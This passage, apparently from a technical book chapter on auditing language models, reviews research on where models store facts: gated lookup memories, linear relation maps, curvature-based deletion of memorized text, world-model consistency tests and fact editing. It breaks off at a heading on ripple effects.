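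The same link makes it possible to remove knowledge by source. In a model with 410 million parameters, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the memory reduced accuracy on the atomic numbers of chemical elements from 70 to 20 percent. The researchers call this result preliminary. The method is also coarse, because the smallest clusters in this model contain about 780,000 documents on average, and removing a block to delete one fact would delete many others. A lot of knowledge also stays in the main weights. When the researchers replaced the matching blocks with a general-purpose block of the same size, the average score on tests of specific knowledge fell only from 45.9 to 41.8 percent, and the score on common knowledge hardly changed.

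DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses a memory called Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced. It works in three steps:

1. At each position in the text, a fixed formula converts the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers in large tables. In the researchers' 27-billion-parameter model, this selects 16 rows.
2. The model joins the rows into one vector and compares it with its current activity, which reflects the wider context.
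3. A gate scales the vector by a number between 0 and 1, depending on how well the two match, and the model adds the result to its activity.

Engram's gate tends to open at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" or "By the way". When Cheng and colleagues switched Engram off, the model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's knowledge. That may be too strong, because the model had never run without Engram in training, so some of the loss could come from the disruption. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, the model with Engram scored 50.7 percent, and a model of the same size built without it scored 48.8 percent. So Engram seems mostly to store knowledge that the main weights would otherwise have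 held.

Widely available models already use this kind of memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram and 552 billion in the rest of the network, and *NGM* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as using a similar design. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's version adds the gated vector directly to the model's activity, while Qwen's also mixes it with vectors from nearby positions.

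For an auditor, Engram's main advantage is that the row numbers depend only on the text. Anyone with the model can calculate which rows "Alexander the Great" uses without running the network, and can also measure how far the gate opens. But the rows contain vectors, which the rest of the network must turn into an answer. The formula also assigns many phrases to the same row, because there are far more possible phrases than rows. Erasing the rows for one name would disturb every other phrase that shares them, and the main weights might still hold part of what the model knows about Alexander.

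## Relations and recited text in pretrained language models

Databases and fact layers are designed to keep facts separate from everything else. An ordinary language model has no such boundary, so researchers have to measure how much of its knowledge depends on shared structure. They can test whether a single rule extracts the same attribute, such as the capital, for every country. They can also delete the parts of the weights that few inputs use and see which abilities get worse.

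### One map for a whole relation

By the middle layers of a language model, the vector at the end of the name "Miles Davis" contains many facts about him. Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the remaining layers turn this vector, $s$, into a final vector, $o$, from which the model reads "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear map per relation could stand in for all those layers:

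$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

They did not fit $W$ to a list of right answers. They calculated it from the model itself:

1. Run the prompt for one musician and record $s$ and $o$.
2. Calculate how fast each entry of $o$ changes as each entry of $s$ changes. This gives a matrix of slopes, $J$.
3. Repeat for eight musicians. $W$ is the average of $J$, and $b$ is the average of $o - Js$.
4. For a musician outside the eight, calculate $\beta W s + b$ and find the word the model would choose from that vector.

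Suppose $s$ and $o$ were single numbers, and one musician had $s = 4$, $o = 10$ and a slope of 2. Then $b$ would be 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, and with $\beta = 1$ the map would predict 12 for a musician with $s = 5$. In practice the slopes are too shallow, and the factor $\beta$ makes up for this. In four relations the researchers checked, the output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between two subjects as the slopes implied.

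The researchers tested 47 relations, covering more than 10,000 facts, mainly on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. They kept only the facts GPT-J could recall. In 48 percent of the relations, the map chose the same next word as GPT-J for most subjects. The clearest failure was on company CEOs, where GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies but no linear method in the study matched its answers more than 6 percent of the time.

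In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a newer open model, OLMo 3 7B (2025), and found the same spread. The table shows how often the map agreed with each model.

| Relation | GPT-J | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | over 80% | 92% |
| Country to capital | 84–87% | 88% |
| Athlete to sport | 78–81% | 95% |
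| Person to occupation | 41–46% | 71% |
| Star to constellation | under 30% | 47% |
| Company to CEO | under 6% | 5% |

The columns are not strictly comparable because, for OLMo 3, the researchers included facts that the model got wrong and chose the best layer and $\beta$ for each relation using the same subjects they then scored.

To find out whether the model uses what the map reads, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backward. They took the final vector for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, and calculated how Miles Davis's vector would have to change to produce it:

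$$\Delta s = W^{-1}\,(o_{\text{guitar}} - o_{\text{trumpet}})$$

(They used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of $W$.) They then added $\Delta s$ to the vector for Miles Davis and let the model continue. Such edits produced the intended answer 81 percent of the time, averaged over the relations. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the layer where the edits worked best for each relation. It is still much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the model's answers changed as the map predicted.

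The most useful experiment for an auditor is the one where the model gives a wrong answer. The researchers wrote 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence again. GPT-J gave the true answer 2 percent of the time, while the map, applied to the last mention of the subject (here, England), gave it 54 percent of the time. An auditor can therefore sometimes use the map to find what a model has stored, even when the prompt has led the model to say something else.

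### Why capitals and not chief executives?

Part of the answer is how often the training text mentions a fact. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together in the training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. The average count for a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with the success of the backward edits. On average, edits succeeded more than 90 percent of the time once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J or 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. It made no difference whether the model reached that count early or late in training.

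A model can also recall facts for which it has no good map. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of the stars, but the edits worked only 44 percent of the time. On average, a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times.

Rohweder and colleagues propose, more specifically, that a map works when the answer is something the entity is known for. They calculated slopes for the prompt "X is known for", which mentions no particular relation, and used them to rank possible next words for each entity. The higher the model's answer to the real question came in that ranking, the better the relation's own map tended to work, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. In the six other models they tested, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and it was 0.55 in Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. This fits the table, since France is known for Paris, but few companies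 are known for their chief executive. In OLMo 3, the maps for people's fathers and mothers agreed with the model only 7 percent of the time.

Some of the high scores overstate how often the map matches the model's answers, because these studies compare only the first token of each answer. OLMo 3 begins its answer with "University" for 54 of the 91 people whose university the researchers asked about. A map that always produced "University" would agree with the model 59 percent of the time, the same score as the real map. For the years in which US presidents were born or elected, the map at first scored 100 percent because the first token was a blank space. After the researchers corrected this, the scores fell to 74 and 79 percent.

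An unbalanced list of answers also inflates scores. The map from landmarks to continents scored 92 percent, but 74 percent of the landmarks in the dataset are in Antarctica. The 48 percent figure for GPT-J comes from the same dataset and counts only first tokens, so it may be somewhat too high.

Shared surnames cause a different problem. When Rohweder and colleagues looked at the words OLMo 3 associated with the actor Barry Sobel, the top ones included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. An auditor who got a wrong reading for the actor might attribute the error to the map, although the model seems to have mixed up the two men.

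### Several parts that add up to one answer

A linear map summarizes what the later layers do without showing how they do it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked inside Pythia 2.8B, the model from the study of athletes and their sports. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they measured how much each attention head and MLP layer adds to the score of each possible next word. They also split each head's contribution by the part of the prompt it came from. Four kinds of component contribute:

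- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read from "country of" and raise the names of many countries, whichever landmark the prompt mentions.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers also raise many countries.

None of these has to identify the answer by itself. If the subject heads add 2 points each to Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 2 points each to Italy and Spain, Italy scores highest, with 4 points.

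The subject heads are not very selective. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". An auditor who examined only that head would correctly learn that the model links Jordan with basketball, but would predict the wrong completion. The relation heads seem to depend hardly at all on the subject, because tampering with the strongest of them did not lower the model's performance on average. Preliminary results suggest that the separation between subject and relation heads is weaker in larger models. The researchers also used only a small set of prompts they wrote by hand.

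The linear maps divide in a similar way. In the formula $\beta W s + b$, only the first term depends on the subject. Rohweder and colleagues swapped parts between the maps for capitals and largest cities, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The complete map for capitals gave the correct answer for 12 of the 22. It still gave 12 correct answers when they replaced its $W$ with the one for largest cities, but none when they kept only $b$. When they put the $W$ for capitals into the map for largest cities, the number of correct answers fell from 12 to 8. So $W$ seems to carry several facts about a country at once, and $b$ seems to select the kind of answer the question calls for.

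Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the entity. They studied 12 relations in two Llama 2 models from 2023. For each relation, they ranked the MLP neurons by how well their activity distinguished questions about it from other questions. They switched off the top 3,000, about 0.4 percent of the MLP neurons in the smaller model. For most relations, accuracy dropped clearly on 50 questions about entities not used to choose the neurons. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

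These neurons do not form a separate module for each relation. Switching them off reduced accuracy to zero in only one case, the countries of landmarks in the larger model. The sets for "father" and "mother" shared 2,053 neurons, although the two lists of facts also share many people. Switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes lowered accuracy on a loosely related one and sometimes raised it. The experiment also doesn't show whether the neurons help to retrieve the answer or only to recognize the question.

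### Reading an answer is not inferring it

A shared map shows that the model retrieves many facts in the same way, but not that the facts follow from a rule. Nothing else about France implies that its capital is called Paris, so the model must have stored that name, and the map only extracts it from the vector for France.

Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrated the difference with their small transformer, which had learned random facts. They froze its MLP layer and gave the entities new embeddings built for an entirely different set of random facts. The model then answered questions about the new facts without further training, so the MLP layer was only selecting answers, not storing them.

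A linear map could itself be a lookup table. The associative matrix for the hundred towns is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere. If a model's later layers worked like that matrix, slopes calculated from eight examples would reproduce the entire table, and the map would give the right answers for subjects outside the eight. Success on new subjects is therefore weaker evidence of structure for this map than for one fitted to eight answers. The exchange between capitals and largest cities makes a pure table unlikely in that case, because a table of largest cities would not contain the capitals.

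A good map lets an auditor read all the answers in a relation with a single tool, but the auditor still has to check each answer, as with the athletes' sports.

### Deleting the weights that few inputs use

The other measurement starts from the weights and needs no list of relations. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted the weights of language models by how widely the models use them across the training data.

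Their measure is the curvature of the loss, the number that training tries to minimize because it is higher the worse a model predicts its text. In a trained model, small changes to the weights tend to raise the loss. If we change the weights by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in some direction (a fixed combination of weights), the loss rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, h\, \varepsilon^2$$

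where $h$ is the curvature in that direction.

Suppose the training data consists of 1,000 passages. Each relies on direction A, with a curvature of 1. Only one passage, which the model can recite, relies on direction B, with a curvature of 100. A change of 0.1 along A raises the loss of every passage by 0.005. The same change along B raises the loss of the recited passage by 0.5, but the average loss by only 0.0005. Earlier research examined examples individually and linked memorization with high curvature. When curvature is averaged over many examples, memorization is linked with low curvature instead, because each memorized passage relies on a different direction.

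A model with billions of weights has far too many directions to measure one by one, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$, it finds the main patterns $v_j$ in the layer's inputs and the main patterns $u_i$ in how the loss responds to its outputs. It then writes the matrix as a sum of pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^T, \qquad \text{curvature of each piece} \approx \lambda_i\, \mu_j$$

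$\mu_j$ is large if the input pattern is common and strong, and $\lambda_i$ is large if the loss is sensitive to the output pattern. The researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three matrices in each of three MLP layers of OLMo 2 7B. The deletion requires no list of memorized passages, although they used one to choose the layers.

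The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting training text and famous quotations | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Before the edit, the model could continue nearly all of the selected training passages word for word for 48 tokens. Afterward it could do so for 3.4 percent of them. It also got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

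The deletion changed the model's arithmetic in a word problem that asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original, up to "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues also show a logic problem that only the edited model got right, but this example is less convincing because the model's steps were faulty, including the claim that "False or not (True)" is true.

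Accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed, while accuracy on the CEOs of companies fell by 78 percent. Accuracy generally fell most on the relations that an older OLMo model had represented least linearly.

Curvature may not be essential for suppressing recitation, though. The researchers also used a standard decomposition that ignores the training data and deleted the weakest components of the matrices. At similar perplexity, this reduced exact recitation to 3.0 percent for training passages and 17.5 percent for quotations, compared with 3.4 and 16.1 percent for the curvature method. Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier that had memorized wrong labels for a tenth of its training pictures. After the curvature edit, the classifier gave the true label for 66.5 percent of those pictures, compared with 58.9 percent after the simpler one.

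### A division or a continuum?

Merullo and colleagues interpret their results as a continuum from memorization to reasoning, and the table supports this interpretation. After the edit, the model kept about four fifths of its factual recall. If the weights divided neatly into a store of facts and a set of rules, the edit should have eliminated factual recall along with recitation.

Arithmetic is the hardest result to classify. It follows rules more strictly than almost any other subject, but performance on it dropped more than factual recall did. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may have a precise method for addition that it uses for nothing else, like the circular code in the small networks for modular addition. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out the second possibility. Curvature measures how many inputs depend on a piece of the weights, so a rule that few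 inputs use would look much like a memorized entry.

The opposite error is also possible. No rule gives a country's largest city, but those facts survived the edit and have good linear maps, probably because so much text mentions them. Both measurements seem to depend heavily on how often a fact appeared in the training data, so an auditor can't use either to decide which answers follow from a checked structure and which need to be checked one by one.

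The apparent location of the boundary also depends on the method used to find it. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) calculated a measure closely related to curvature exactly, layer by layer, in networks small enough to allow it. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise, whose labels it could only memorize. When they kept only the 45 most important directions in the first layer, the classifier did nearly as well as it could on ordinary pictures but recognized fewer than 30 percent of the noise images. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the two kinds of image.

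When 10 percent of the pictures had wrong labels, the separation was much clearer if the researchers measured importance only on correctly labeled pictures. This is a problem for an auditor, who usually doesn't know in advance which of a model's training examples are wrong.

The same researchers trained small transformers on a fixed set of calculation tasks until they had memorized the tasks and become worse at new ones. Deleting the less important directions in an MLP layer recovered about half of the lost ability. Doing the same in the attention layer made the models worse. This suggests that memorized material can sometimes hide a more general skill that is still in the weights.

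Memorization is concentrated at certain tokens in a recited text, but no clear boundary separates them from the rest. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compared the probability a model gives each token with the probability from a reference model that has seen less of the same text. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models should predict "is" equally well, but only a model that has memorized the sentence should predict the digits. Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, including one with Qwen3, a tenth of the positions accounted for 30 to 89 percent of the model's total advantage over the reference. But the model had at least a slight advantage at 47 to 94 percent of positions, and a large advantage at one position can also come from legitimate learning.

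Recitation is still the easiest of these abilities to test directly, as long as the model has to write the passage by itself. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) first searched for memorized text by having OLMo 7B predict each word from the true words before it. This produced 6,831 candidates, but the model closely reproduced only 634 of them when it had to continue from the opening alone. For each of these 634 passages, the researchers edited a few neurons, changing their output rather than switching them off because the same neurons can serve other purposes. After the edits, they generated 21 continuations per passage in different ways, and for 24 percent of the passages at least one still closely matched the original. An auditor who tried only one continuation could have missed some of these.

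## A street map inferred from taxi rides, and whether the structure is real

An auditor can compare a recited passage with the original text, but a model's internal map is harder to check because the model can give right answers without having a consistent map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops tests for whether such a map is consistent and applies them to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan.

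Their street network has 4,580 intersections. Each training route consists of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the model learns to predict the next direction. The researchers trained separate models on three kinds of route:

- the shortest route between two points
- the shortest route after random changes to the length of each street, which imitate traffic
- random walks

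All the models chose a legal turn almost every time. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. A linear probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from the last layer with 91 to 99 percent accuracy.

### Two tests for a consistent map

A model can make legal moves in a game without keeping track of the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

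The researchers therefore treat the city as a finite automaton, a system with a fixed list of states and rules for which moves are legal in each state and where they lead. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two states in the smallest version of such a system, at least one sequence of moves is legal from one state but not from the other. That sequence may be several moves long, so testing only the next move can miss the difference.

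Suppose a town has four junctions at the corners of a square block. Two-way streets run along the north, east and south sides, but the west side has no street.

| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| Northwest | east |
| Northeast | west, south |
| Southeast | north, west |
| Southwest | east |

Every taxi starts at the northeast corner. The two tests then work as follows:

- Sequence compression checks whether routes to the same place get the same continuations. "West, east, south" and "south, north, south" both end at the southeast corner. If the model allows "west, east" after one of these routes but not after the other, its map is inconsistent.
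- Sequence distinction checks whether routes to different places get different continuations. "West" ends at the northwest corner and "south, west" at the southwest corner. Only east is legal at either corner, so a model that confuses them still gets the next turn right. But "east, south" is legal from the northwest corner and illegal from the southwest, and the model should treat it accordingly.

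In the compression test for Manhattan, the researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route in a pair and checked whether the model gave every turn in them a probability of at least 1 percent after the other route. The pair failed if any turn fell below that threshold. The distinction test measures recall, the share of real differences between two places that the model captures, and precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are real.

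| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on random walks distinguished places almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests. It passed all of them when the researchers compared only the next turn.

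### Impossible streets and detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. They started from the true positions of the intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The map for the random-walk model contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. Random errors don't seem to explain these flaws, because when the researchers corrupted true routes at random, at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

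They then introduced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The table shows how many routes were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

With 75 percent detours, the random-walk model's score fell further, to 51 percent, when each detour was the legal turn the model ranked lowest. An auditor who tested only ordinary trips would have found almost no errors in any of these models. The models trained to find short routes did so very well but had the least consistent maps.

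The tests also distinguished two models of the board game Othello that had done about equally well on older tests. The one trained on championship games scored 0 percent on compression, and the one trained on artificial games scored 98 percent. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved every seating puzzle in the study but scored only 21 percent on compression when tested on different clues that left the same possible seating plans.

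### Losing one's place on a good map

Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the same random-walk model and concluded that its map is highly accurate. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activity when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. For 99.6 percent of the intersections they tested, the resulting vectors identified the taxi's position on new rides with at least 90 percent accuracy.

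To test whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers changed its apparent position by subtracting the vector for the current intersection and adding the vector for another one next to the destination. In 200 test scenes, the model then chose the turn leading from the new position to the destination 93 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when they used the vectors of random intersections. The model also represents streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection's vector and then gave the model a turn, the vector for the correct next intersection grew most in 77 percent of cases.

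The impossible streets come mainly from interference. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as vectors in a few hundred dimensions, so the vectors overlap. On long rides that are still far from their destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and noise can make the wrong intersection's vector the strongest. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors, so many of these errors are harmless, like confusing the two western corners of the four-junction town. Confusing less similar intersections can produce an illegal turn.

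The compression test seems to measure the difficulty of the rest of the ride as well as the consistency of the map, so an auditor shouldn't attribute a low score to the map alone. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and the model had the right intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they moved the destination farther away and left the routes unchanged, the score fell from 98 to 17 percent. Continually strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the score only from 52 to 69 percent, so a weak signal may not fully explain the failures.

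This defense does not extend to the two models trained on shortest routes. With the same method, the researchers could identify only 13 to 17 percent of intersections with 90 percent accuracy in those models. The earlier probe was right at least 91 percent of the time on them. The two methods differ, but the earlier figure is also an average over rides, so it gives busy intersections more weight and can hide large gaps in the map.

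Changing how a model is trained can improve the map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes models that also learn to predict their own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a probe recovered 95 percent of the streets from such a model and 82 percent from an ordinary one of the same size. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression scores from training a model to predict several tokens at once.

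### A readable map and a consistent one

The probes that Gurnee and Tegmark fitted to Llama 2 test whether the model's map is readable, meaning that a probe can turn the model's activity for each place into roughly correct coordinates. A readable map can still be inconsistent, meaning that answers the model reaches in different ways disagree, because a probe checks one place at a time and the model may not use the coordinates when it answers.

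A consistent map may also be hard to read if the auditor looks for the wrong format. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes a Sudoku model that represents the board by rows, columns and boxes, although a human analyst would expect it to do so cell by cell.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did worse on smaller areas. In the largest Llama 2 model, they accounted for 91 percent of the variation in position worldwide, 86 percent within the United States and 36 percent within New York City. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole borough of New York out of the probes' training data, the error rose to 0.43, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probes also accounted for 84 percent of the variation in when historical figures died and 89 percent in when songs, films and books came out.

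To check whether the model uses this information, the researchers looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. In the smallest Llama 2 model, setting a "time neuron" to different values changed the decade that the model gave for a song, a film and a book. Switching off a "space neuron" made the model worse at predicting a town's climate type, and switching off another made it worse at predicting "Europe" after "one of the oldest cities in". These neurons affect related text, but the researchers listed only the ten passages that each neuron affected most, and the experiments don't show that the model works out distances or directions from coordinates.

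To test how much of the probes' accuracy requires a map, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied the same kind of probe to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. The average of the vectors for the words in a place's name accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variation in position. Fixed vectors for Wikipedia entries, which also identify which place a name refers to, accounted for 79 percent, compared with about 89 percent for the smallest Llama 2 model.

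A probe could score about 96 percent even if a model had only a marker for each country, so a score of about 90 percent isn't evidence that a model can place anything correctly within a country. Barenholtz tested this directly and found that the correlation between predicted and true latitude within countries was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for one set of word vectors. Llama 2 seems to have some finer geographic information, since half of its predictions were within about 760 kilometers of the right spot, compared with 2,450 kilometers for the Wikipedia vectors. But most of its advantage over word vectors comes from putting places in the right country.

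### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A model can also answer one kind of question almost perfectly and fail on a closely related one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets around their suns. Its predictions of where the planets would go next had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers had generated the orbits with Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance $r$ between them:

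$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

They then trained the model further to predict the strength of this force and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which does not include the distance. When they trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

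The experiment is part of a broader method that extends the two taxi tests to new tasks. The researchers repeatedly train a model on small artificial datasets whose answers depend only on the true state of the world. They then check whether it gives the same answer for inputs in the same state and different answers for inputs in different states. Othello models did poorly on these checks. A model trained to draw the board often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one.

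The method tests what a model learns easily, which may differ from what it already uses to predict orbits. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) found a more basic problem with the orbit model. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbors. A linear probe of the learned codes reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a model with such a rough map cannot calculate distances reliably, let alone forces.

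The researchers trained other transformers on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. A model given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. When they gave the model only the most recent positions, its activity represented the forces instead. Both methods can predict the next position, so an auditor can't tell from good predictions alone which one a model uses. The difference matters because the ellipse alone doesn't answer questions about forces.

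### Two networks with the same output

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its color, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network evolved in Picbreeder, a search with no fixed target. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. When they drew each neuron's activity as an image, they found that the two networks build the skull in very different ways.

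They call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. In a fractured representation, separate pieces do the same job in different contexts, such as one method of addition for calculus and another for physics. In an entangled one, parts that should be independent affect each other, so changing the hair color in a picture might also change the leaves in the background.

A symmetric picture is easier to audit when the network's structure guarantees the symmetry. A single neuron can compute a bell-shaped function of a pixel's horizontal position, which has the same value at matching points on the left and right. If the network uses horizontal position only through this neuron, the whole picture must be symmetric, and an auditor needs to check only half of it. A network that draws the two halves separately can produce the same picture, but the auditor has to check both.

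If two networks always produce the same outputs, no test of those outputs can tell them apart. This hardly matters for a single picture, because an auditor can check every pixel. It matters more for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs to check, and for any model that somebody later edits. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, the evolved networks were much better at changing one meaningful feature of a picture at a time. These networks each produce only one picture, so the idea that large language models are also fractured is still a hypothesis.

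### Moving a model's state along a curve

A causal test can provide evidence that outputs alone cannot. Many such tests push a model's activity in a straight line, but some structures are curved. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested a curved structure in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activity over all questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, then replaced the model's activity with points along it.

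When researchers moved the model's activity along the ring from Monday to Thursday, its answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line, the answer tended to jump between days that are not neighbors. On an idealized ring with a radius of 1, neighboring days are about 51 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the center. The model's activity would rarely be that close to the center when it answers an ordinary question.

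The table shows how far the model's answers strayed from its usual pattern of answers, with 0 meaning not at all.

| Subject | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The researchers also worked backward, starting with a natural sequence of answers and searching for activity that would produce it. The resulting path was closer to the fitted curve than a straight line was, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24. The approach also works on surfaces. When a prompt taught the model a grid of arbitrary words, moving along one direction of the fitted surface changed the row and mostly left the column unchanged.

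*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar effect when a model predicts numbers scattered around an average. Pushing the average from 300 toward 700 in a straight line made the predictions too spread out along the way, but following the curve preserved their spread.

These experiments are good evidence that a model's answers depend on where its activity falls along the curve, but weaker evidence that the model calculates with the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues worked at layer 28 of a 32-layer model, where the activity may already represent a nearly finished answer. They also used the correct answers to group the activity before fitting the curve, so an auditor would need those answers too.

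### The standard for an audit

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a formal definition of what it means to use a world model. A network that turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$ uses one if its calculation splits into two steps,

$$f(x) = g(h(x))$$

where $h(x)$ matches a simplified state of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, $x$ might be a camera image, $h(x)$ the robot's position on a floor plan and $f(x)$ a command to the motors. The definition also requires checks that the match is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

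To rely on a structure in place of checking every answer, an auditor would need to show three things:

1. The structure is present. A probe should find it in groups left out of the fitting, such as whole countries, and do better than a simple baseline such as word vectors.
2. The model uses it. Changing the structure should change the model's answers in the way the structure predicts.
3. It is complete over the inputs that matter. The model should contain every relevant part of the structure and keep using it correctly under all the conditions in which people will rely on its answers.

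The random-walk taxi model meets the first two requirements for nearly all intersections but not the third. Its position signal drops sharply when it has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Both conditions hold in 0.1 percent of the situations in its training data and 5.4 percent of those in the test with distant destinations. An auditor who sampled rides like those in training would rarely see the problem, though that might be acceptable if people used the model only for short trips.

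A mathematical proof would be the strictest way to establish completeness, but such proofs have so far covered only much smaller networks. Without one, the auditor has to search for conditions in which the structure fails, and the model's internals can help. Beckmann and colleagues found that the position signal is weaker before most illegal turns than during harmless slips. An auditor might therefore use a weak signal as a warning that the next turn is unreliable, although the researchers did not test this use.

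## Edited and implanted facts in pretrained language models

An auditor who understands how a model stores facts should be able to predict the effect of changing one. In the family experiment, the accuracy of a bilinear probe predicted which models would stay consistent after an edit. Pretrained language models are a harder case because nobody knows in advance how they connect facts.

Suppose an editor changes a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the edit is consistent, the model should answer as follows.

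| Type of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of… | Rome |
| Paraphrase | Where should I fly to see the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Reverse | Which famous iron tower stands in Rome? | The Eiffel Tower |
| Consequence | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
| Unrelated | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | Same as before |

If the model stored each answer as a separate entry, only the first would change.

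### Ripple effects

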